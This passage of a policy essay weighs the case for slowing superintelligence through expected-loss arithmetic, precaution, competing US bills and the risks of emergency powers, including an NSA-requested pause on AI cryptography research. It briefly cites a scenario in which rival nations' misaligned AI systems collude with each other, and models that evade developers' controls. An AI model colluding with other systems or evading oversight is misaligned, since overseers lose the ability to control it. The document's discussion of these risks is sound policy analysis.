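This is a good argument for studying the danger, which requires little sacrifice. It is less helpful for deciding how much to give up to avoid it. Waiting for warmer weather would have delayed a shuttle launch only briefly, whereas Plan A postpones superintelligence for ten years. The aviation figure is also too strict a standard for granting permission. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that something fails less than once in 10 million attempts, engineers need about 30 million attempts without a failure, which is impossible for a risk that can be taken only once. Without a very good theory, no developer could meet this standard, so a government that required it would in effect be banning superintelligence.

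Price's principle also applies to disasters a plan might cause. A war over data centres or a lasting global tyranny would be a very big bang too, so people should take those dangers seriously even if they are unlikely.

### Probability times loss

Under the expected-loss rule, a precaution is worth taking when:

p × L > C

Here p is how much the precaution lowers the probability of a disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the precaution. American courts have used a version of the rule since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand applied it to a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor.

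Suppose a slowdown costs 2% of a $120 trillion world economy every year for ten years, or $24 trillion in total. Suppose it would halve the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people, and that officials value each life at $1 million. The loss from extinction would then be $8,000 trillion.

| Chance of extinction without a slowdown | Expected loss that the slowdown prevents | Is it worth $24 trillion? |
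|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 trillion | Yes |
| 3% | $120 trillion | Yes |
| 0.38% | $15 trillion | No |
| 0.01% | $0.4 trillion | No |

The slowdown breaks even at a 0.6% chance of extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Under the same rule and costs, the expert should support the slowdown and the superforecaster should oppose it.

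The other figures are debatable too. If the slowdown removed only a tenth of the risk, it would break even at 3%. American agencies have usually valued a life at around ten times the figure used here, which would lower the break-even point to 0.06%, and the superforecaster's estimate would then justify the slowdown. Someone who also counts all the people who would never be born can make L so large that the tiniest probability justifies almost any cost. The rule then no longer helps anyone decide, because a critic can make the same argument against the slowdown by citing a tiny chance that it leads to a permanent tyranny.

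### Estimates that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of calculation should not guide policy at all. In passages of *AI as Normal Technology* that the AI Futures Project quotes, they argue that a probability must be based on either similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have neither basis, so they are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

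They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show this. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question.

The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider speculative, are not much better founded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either. The project's members object most to treating great uncertainty as a reason to act as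 if AI were certainly safe.

They are right, since doubts about an estimate don't reduce it to zero. But doubts may affect what a government is entitled to do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to measure the harm of breaking this principle. The project's members ask whether rules against biased AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, would pass the same test. Probably few regulations would pass if one reasonable objector were enough to block them. The principle is more useful as a matter of degree, with governments needing better evidence for harsher restrictions.

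### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan take that approach in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- **Precaution.** The government restricts an activity because of harm it expects, before any has occurred. This is more extraordinary if a less restrictive measure would also work.
- **Burdens on people who are not responsible.** The government restricts a toolmaker, for example, because a criminal might misuse the tool.
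- **Bypassing normal government.** Officials rely on emergency declarations or executive orders instead of legislation.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three features, but each one it has means it requires stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan regard American export controls on chips as modest, and they place voluntary testing before release fairly low on the scale.

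They give an example of lawmakers narrowing an extraordinary proposal. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Plan A is precautionary. It would not bypass normal government if legislatures approved the treaty. Whether it burdens people who are not responsible for the danger depends on the measure. Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about misuse, in which a criminal uses a company's product to do harm. If a company's own system escaped its control, the company would be directly responsible, so a limit on its training runs would not burden people who are not responsible. A limit on robots or phone chips would, because their manufacturers had nothing to do with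 the danger.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer resilience as the less restrictive alternative. It is convincing for pathogens and cyberattacks. The AI Futures Project answers that resilience would not work against misaligned AI if the defenders' own AI systems were misaligned too. In the worst branch of one of its scenarios, China and the US each rely on misaligned systems for protection, and the two systems make a deal.

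### Why strict precaution rules out everything

Some versions of the precautionary principle forbid any activity that might do serious harm until its supporters prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids every course of action, including the precautions. A regulator who keeps a medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to offer clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

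Under this strict rule, companies could not build a superintelligence, because it might kill everyone. But governments could not stop them either, because nobody can prove that a halt would not lead to war or repression. A halt would also delay new medicines. More than 60 million people die every year, and if faster AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Valuing each life at $1 million adds $60 trillion to the cost of the slowdown in the earlier example and raises the break-even point from 0.6% to 2.1%. The median AI expert should still support the slowdown, but the margin is much smaller.

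Scott Alexander accepts much of this. In *Introducing Plan A*, he calls stopping technological progress historically one of the worst bets anyone can make. He adds that telling people to do it only when it is justified doesn't help, because everyone who has opposed a technology thought their case was justified. He supports Plan A partly because he expects it to deliver cures and economic growth sooner than most of its critics expect them without any slowdown. If he is right, the delay sacrifices little by the critics' own forecasts, though a great deal compared with a race that happened to go well.

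Sunstein thought it sensible to deal with a danger before it was certain. He also defended what he called an anti-catastrophe principle for the worst outcomes, when nobody can assign them a probability, as long as officials consider the precaution's costs and the new risks it creates. The planners don't need a stronger principle than this, though they would have to assess the risks of Plan A as carefully as those of AI.

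### Compared with what?

Alexander also thinks critics should have to say what they would do instead. He reports that Daniel Kokotajlo wants Plan A to serve as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes banning data centres, or gutting safety rules to compete with China, people ask where that would lead and whether the outcome would be as good as Plan A's. Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens only in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. He therefore thinks opponents of Plan A should consider what a frightened government would do without it.

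This is a reasonable demand, but it would be unfair to compare Plan A under the scenario's unfailingly wise American leaders with muddling through under real politicians. Critics are entitled to ask how Plan A would go with the politicians countries actually have.

Decentralists also think nobody knows enough to choose a final state, so they have a reason not to describe one of their own. They can reasonably offer a procedure instead, such as rules for who may stop a dangerous model and on what evidence. Companies and lawmakers have started to write such procedures into bills.

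### Approval first, or a case in court

In August 2026, Sexton argued in *Check Before Launch* that the US should vet the most capable models before release, as it has long done with other products that affect health and safety. He acknowledged that catastrophic harm from AI was still theoretical, but said the models' capabilities, especially in hacking, were already real.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put this into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Independent organisations would test advanced models, and a company would need approval before releasing one.

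Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would leave a model on the market unless the government could justify removing it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block only a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

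That report would not be enough for the Commerce Department to block a model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

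The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework with a third arrangement. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate each leading model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

| | Who produces the evidence | How strong it must be | What happens if it is inconclusive |
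|---|---|---|---|
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent organisations that test the model | Enough for the regulator to approve release | The company cannot release the model |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Independent evaluators, and then the Commerce Department in court | Enough to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of one of the listed kinds | The company can release the model |
| **Framework with a CAISI deadline** | Government testers | No particular level, because the testers cannot block release | The company can release the model |

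The default also determines who suffers when the testers are short of staff. The CAISI deadline would let untested models reach the public, whereas the MONITOR Act would make safe models wait.

Anthropic's draft conflicts with Price's principle because it would require the government to show that a risk was imminent, whether the risk threatened 51 people or everyone alive. Waiting until a danger is imminent is reasonable for harm that people can survive and correct, but it may leave no time to prevent harm that they can't.

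A government can find it hard to defend a ban in court. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome measure would fail. Asbestos had killed many thousands of people by then, whereas a regulator trying to stop a superintelligence would have no deaths to cite as evidence.

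Even so, there are good reasons to involve a judge. In June the White House had forced two of Anthropic's models out of service on evidence that Mowshowitz considered weak, and a court might have prevented that. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from this kind of action. Lawmakers could provide the same protection at less risk by letting a regulator hold back a model for 30 days and requiring a judge's approval for a longer delay.

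Neither proposal is law. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

Anthropic's text is still a draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino's specific promise concerned the wording that would override state laws, so the court requirement may well remain. Anthropic's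 bill was not among the serious frontier AI bills in Congress that Hashim and colleagues counted on 4 December.

Schiff's approach would not fully satisfy the planners either. A licence for release would not prevent harm from a model while only its developer is using it, and the planners expect the most dangerous systems to start out that way. The SAFE AI Act, another draft in Congress, would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally.

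### A burden that varies

Governments could require stronger evidence for actions that are harder to reverse or that force more on people who have not agreed to them, instead of choosing one default for everything. This rule would apply to companies as well as governments.

Suppose companies race to build superintelligence without any restraint. Much of what they do would be easy to reverse. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot within hours, but it can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, and nobody could take back a superintelligence that had escaped control. The companies would expose 8 billion people to a danger that very few had accepted, even if this isn't coercion in the usual sense. Krier should find this hard to dismiss, because in his own bargaining scheme a factory has to pay the neighbours who breathe its fumes. Under this rule, companies would need little evidence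 to release ordinary products and a great deal to build a superintelligence.

A global halt would be much more openly coercive. Governments would have to inspect data centres, punish researchers who broke the rules and perhaps threaten countries that refused to join. They could lift the halt later, but they could not bring back people who had died waiting for a cure, and they might keep the inspection powers. A halt therefore needs strong evidence too, and more the longer it is meant to last. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. They should need a stronger case than someone proposing a two-year halt, even if inspectors would do the same work under both. With an expiry date, supporters would also have to make their case again to renew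 the halt.

Milder measures need much less evidence. Reporting rules and whistleblower protections are easy to repeal and impose little on anyone, and the AI Futures Project notes that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both, as it does. Holding back one model for a month also does limited, temporary harm to one company, but Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before doing so.

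The rule favours planners on the final step to superintelligence, and decentralists on worldwide limits on robots and consumer chips. It doesn't settle the choice between a race and a halt, because a race could have more irreversible effects, a halt would involve more coercion, and the rule gives no way to weigh one against the other. People who most fear losing control to AI will give more weight to irreversibility, while those who most fear governments will give more to coercion. If neither side can produce strong enough evidence, a short halt at least lets people change their minds later, provided governments can enforce it without a war and will let it end.

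## Does urgency justify emergency measures?

A short halt is a poor compromise if governments never end it, and governments have often been slow to give up powers they took in a hurry. Decentralists therefore distrust the planners' claim that AI is improving too fast for governments to wait for complete evidence. They reply that people who want power have always said there was no time to argue, so a claim of urgency is itself a reason for suspicion.

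Critics sometimes suspect the motives of people who say AI is urgent. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, points out that the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology. He thinks their usual forecast, that human-level AI is five to 20 years away, is convenient for them because it is near enough to attract huge investment and distant enough to postpone accountability. This criticism fits AI companies better than it fits the AI Futures Project, which sells no AI and wants to cut the companies' profits. People can also raise a false alarm sincerely, so the decentralists' argument shouldn't depend on anybody lying.

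### How an issue becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave an account that doesn't depend on motives in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their view, calling something a matter of security is an act, much as making a promise is. A leader who does it tells people that unless they deal with this threat first, nothing else will matter, and claims the right to use measures that normal politics would not allow. They called this securitization. A researcher who studies a case of it asks four questions:

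1. Who declares the threat?
2. What do they say needs saving?
3. Which audience has to accept the claim?
4. Which rules do they then set aside?

A declaration of emergency succeeds only if its audience accepts it. In some fields officials hardly need to persuade anyone any more. Buzan and his colleagues remarked that in the Netherlands it was enough to mention dykes. They generally preferred to keep issues in normal politics, where people can argue about drawbacks and alternatives, but accepted that this isn't always possible.

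Three recent cases show how much emergencies can differ. Krier argues that Plan A creates a standing emergency. In December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency. The same week, news came out that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research.

| | Plan A, as Krier sees it | Sanders's speech | The NSA's request |
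|---|---|---|---|
| **Who declares the threat** | A group of forecasters | A senator | An intelligence agency |
| **What needs saving** | Humanity | American jobs and institutions, and the human race | American secrets, and encrypted data in general |
| **Which audience must accept it** | Governments and the public | Congress and voters | A few AI companies |
| **Which rules they set aside** | Companies' freedom to train models and keep their methods secret | None so far | Researchers' freedom to investigate and publish |

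Krier objects that the planners' picture of AI rapidly improving itself serves to "legitimise a state of emergency", and that they now extend this framing to the whole next decade. He finds the constant alarm dangerous. He also complains that in their scenario people can adapt only under "a comprehensive emergency regime".

His point about duration is good. People tolerate emergency measures partly because they expect normal rules to return and somebody to examine what officials did. After ten years, the measures would be the normal rules. But under Plan A, governments would agree to a treaty and regulators would have to show their evidence, so the plan does not depend on rule by decree. It is closer to a lasting system of regulation that its supporters justify by urgency.

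### A speech in the Senate and a secret request

Sanders's declaration of a national emergency over AI had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed the speech, and his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both houses. His Senate office presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their word, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards.

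Sanders used the language of emergency to ask for an ordinary law. The public may be receptive. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In November, voters passed 46 of 47 measures that restricted data centres. But people can fear AI, or dislike a data centre next door, without wanting the government to suspend any rules.

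The NSA's request for a pause came closer to actually suspending the rules. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traces the request to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, and the matter stayed secret for months.

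*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that all three companies had complied. Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at important findings. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

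The public heard confusing messages. On 2 December the NSA called the companies' discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the flaws were no immediate threat to the public. They did not mention a pause, and they declined to publish their methods.

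Some of the secrecy had a good reason, because explaining a flaw before people have replaced the encryption helps attackers. Bostrom's imaginary Szilard faced the same problem. VandeHei compares the NSA's reviews of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" but still approves of them, and Sam Altman says the government is right to make these decisions.

But secrecy also kept out the people most likely to notice a mistake. Independent cryptographers could not warn the NSA against a pause they did not know about. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans are not allowed to do. Some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the US government classified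 it.

### Protecting humanity or protecting one nation

The NSA did two quite different things in December. It told organisations to switch to newer encryption, which protects anyone who follows the advice, including a bank in Shanghai. A first look at new flaws would mainly protect the United States, and would also help an agency that breaks other countries' codes.

Gideon Futerman thinks this difference determines whether emergency talk makes the world safer. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), he criticised *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence soon, thought it would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, and wanted the US to stay ahead of China. He also wanted the lead for safety, arguing that a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could slow down at the critical moment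 without losing its lead.

Futerman replied that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to describe. Futerman argued that if Americans see AI as a threat to their nation, they will pursue secrecy, military force and a larger lead, and China will do the same. A joint moratorium, which Aschenbrenner hardly considered, becomes an obvious option once people see AI as a threat to all humanity. Futerman thought AI safety researchers had enough influence on the debate to resist the framing of AI as a national threat.

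The argument resembles Ngo's about creating a race by talking about one, and it has the same weakness. Governments and companies had military and commercial reasons to race before anyone wrote essays about it. But the way a government frames the situation still affects which measures it considers, as the NSA's plan for a first look suggests.

Futerman relied on the political scientist Nathan Sears, whose dissertation *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023) examined how states responded to threats to all humanity. Macrosecuritization means declaring an emergency on behalf of something larger than a nation. Sears found that the great powers usually failed to do this, because each came to treat the threat as a matter of its own national security.

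Atomic weapons are the clearest example. In 1946 the US proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments said that atomic war threatened civilisation, but neither would accept the risk of being weaker than the other. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

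Sears's finding suggests that governments may declare too few emergencies on behalf of humanity, even if citizens are right to suspect them of declaring too many on behalf of the nation. The tendency to declare too few is harder to establish, because humanity has survived every threat he studied, and a government that did less than scientists wanted may have done enough. There are also exceptions, such as the Montreal Protocol. Still, if Sears is right, people can infer little about the danger of superintelligence from a government's calm about it.

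His work also suggests how Plan A might go wrong. A president who adopted it to save humanity could gradually start running it to save the US, and the same inspectors would start to treat what they learned about Chinese data centres as intelligence.

### What happens to emergency powers

Officials often keep emergency powers after the reason for them has gone. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest declared by Franklin Roosevelt during the banking crisis of 1933. Together they activated about 470 provisions of federal law. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in 1979 over the hostages in Iran. The hostages came home in 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency for more than 40 years.

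Cases like these don't show how often it happens. Most emergencies over floods and storms end without attracting much attention, and many of the long American ones were declared to impose sanctions on foreign governments, which barely affect the rights of people at home. Comparisons between countries give better evidence of the effects.

About nine in ten of the world's constitutions provide for emergencies. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared constitutions to see whether these provisions help governments deal with natural disasters. They found, unexpectedly, that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in disasters of similar severity. Of the explanations they considered, they thought the most plausible was that governments used disasters as a pretext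 to increase their power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. A country that normally had a 4% chance of such a decline in a given year would have a 7% chance under a state of emergency.

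Neither study proves that emergency powers caused the damage. A war or an uprising can harm a democracy whatever the government declares, and badly run countries may be more likely to write constitutions that favour the executive. An earthquake is also a poor model for superintelligence, because most of the country survives it and can vote afterwards. But planners who want strong emergency powers can't assume that these at least save lives, because stronger powers were associated with more deaths across the disasters that Bjørnskov and Voigt studied.

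Planners answer that laws can put time limits on emergency measures, but expiry dates have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in about six weeks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The NSA used one of the other two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote on that provision repeatedly, and it renewed the provision each time while the public didn't know about the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the provision first came up for renewal after Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013.

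### Whether an accurate warning can be alarmist

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project agrees with Krier that alarmism is dangerous, but it defines alarmism as spreading exaggerated fears and denies that its own are exaggerated. By that definition, whether Plan A is alarmist depends on how dangerous AI is. This is fair up to a point, since a doctor who correctly diagnoses cancer is not an alarmist, even if the diagnosis frightens the patient.

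But part of Krier's complaint would hold even if the planners were right about the danger. People who have heard accurate warnings for ten years may become too tired to react, or so used to exceptional measures that they stop asking whether each one is necessary.

The project's members also reply that governments already have such powers over AI companies, and that Plan A would make it harder for a government to bully companies. Plan A would let the public see how officials decided to block a model and whether that model was any more dangerous than its competitors, which the public can't see now.

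A critic in the comments called the first part of this disingenuous, because a president who uses such powers spends a lot of political capital and may lose in court. A co-author conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which is a drawback for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

The cryptography pause supports the planners more than the critic. Without invoking any known law or going to court, the government got three of the world's leading AI companies to stop a line of research. VandeHei reports that the government has also rejected or pulled back several models. The alternative to public emergency powers may therefore be emergency powers used in private. But Plan A's transparency would not fully solve the problem of secrecy, because officials could not have published their reasons in detail without helping people find the flaws.

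### Thinking before the emergency

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry offers planners a better answer in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011). She observes that leaders who declare an emergency usually imply that there is no time for thought, so everyone else should stop deliberating and obey. She argues that people can do the thinking beforehand. A person whose heart has stopped may suffer brain damage within minutes, too little time for a bystander to work out what to do. But a bystander who has learned CPR can act well without orders, because other people worked out the procedure years earlier.

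Her larger example is Switzerland, which for decades required enough shelter places for its whole population in case of nuclear war. The Swiss argued about the cost and the rules in peacetime, and everyone had a place. Scarry argues that such preparation prevents rule by decree, because people who already know what to do have less need of a ruler to decide for them.

On this view, the less time people will have to decide in a crisis, the more they should decide now. Legislatures could specify in 2027 what evidence would justify stopping a training run, how long the stop could last and which court would hear an appeal. If that evidence appeared in 2029, an official could act within a day under rules that critics had had two years to challenge.

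Scarry's examples fit preparation in general better than they fit Plan A. Doctors learned what works in CPR from many patients, but nobody has handled a superintelligence. Her kind of preparation also spreads the ability to act among ordinary people. Plan A does some of this by publishing research, but its last resort is for one government to cripple another's data centres, and a few people would have to decide on that quickly and probably in secret. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Scarry criticised nuclear weapons for concentrating power in much the same way.

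### The plan that happens to be ready

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander borrows Milton Friedman's point about crises and ready-made plans but omits Friedman's remark, in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, that the crisis could be "actual or perceived". That remark supports Krier as much as Alexander, since a false alarm can get a ready plan adopted as easily as a real crisis can.

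Friedman's proposal for floating exchange rates is a benign example. He made it in 1953, when few governments would consider it. The fixed-rate system collapsed in the early 1970s, and by the time the major currencies were floating in 1973, economists had had 20 years to criticise the idea. The Patriot Act is a less comforting example, because it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years and Congress passed it before many members could have studied it. The writer Naomi Klein quotes Friedman's remark in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) as evidence that free-market economists exploited disasters to impose policies that voters would have refused.

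So far, Plan A is more like the first example. The AI Futures Project published it with its supporting calculations, and Krier, Ngo and many others have been criticizing it since July. But a frightened government is unlikely to adopt the whole plan. It would probably start with the parts that give it more control, such as the register of chips and the inspections. Transparency and the limits on surveillance would restrain the government itself, so officials would have a strong reason to postpone them.

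Alexander's challenge to opponents is still a good one. If a crisis comes and Plan A is the only detailed proposal, governments may adopt it even if Krier's objections are sound. Decentralists who fear this could write their own emergency plan, with money ready for hospitals and power companies, a short list of temporary powers and a court to supervise them. They could still muddle through the rest of the time.

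### Identity cards after the war

In September 1939 Britain introduced compulsory identity cards because of the war. The law was to last until the government formally declared the emergency over, which it never did. In December 1950 a policeman stopped a driver, Clarence Willcock, who refused to show his card. The judges upheld his conviction but criticised the police for using a wartime law this way, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

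The emergency had been real. Germany bombed British cities and might have invaded, so Willcock's treatment does not show that the danger was invented. The mistake was to let the government that held the emergency powers decide when the emergency was over.

An AI treaty could avoid that mistake by ending on a fixed date unless each country's legislature voted to renew it, and by requiring officials to tell legislators before the vote how they had used their powers. Adopting it early would also help. In the planners' scenario, a president makes the deal in 2029 after several alarming incidents, when people would be least inclined to read the details. The critics' suspicion is a strong reason to do more of the work before then, and to reject any version that the government can extend by itself.

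It is not a reason to think superintelligence is safe. Buzan and his colleagues deliberately left aside whether a threat was real, because leaders declare real and imaginary threats in much the same way. Suppose someone gives a danger a 10% chance of being real. They think leaders would declare an emergency 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. After a declaration, they should put the chance at:

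(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

An emergency declaration from leaders who raise false alarms this often is very weak evidence of danger, but it still raises the chance slightly. If they declared emergencies equally often whether or not the danger was real, the chance of real danger would stay at 10%. It would fall only if they were less likely to declare an emergency when the danger was real than when it wasn't. Anyone who wants to show that the danger is small has to argue from evidence about AI itself, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.
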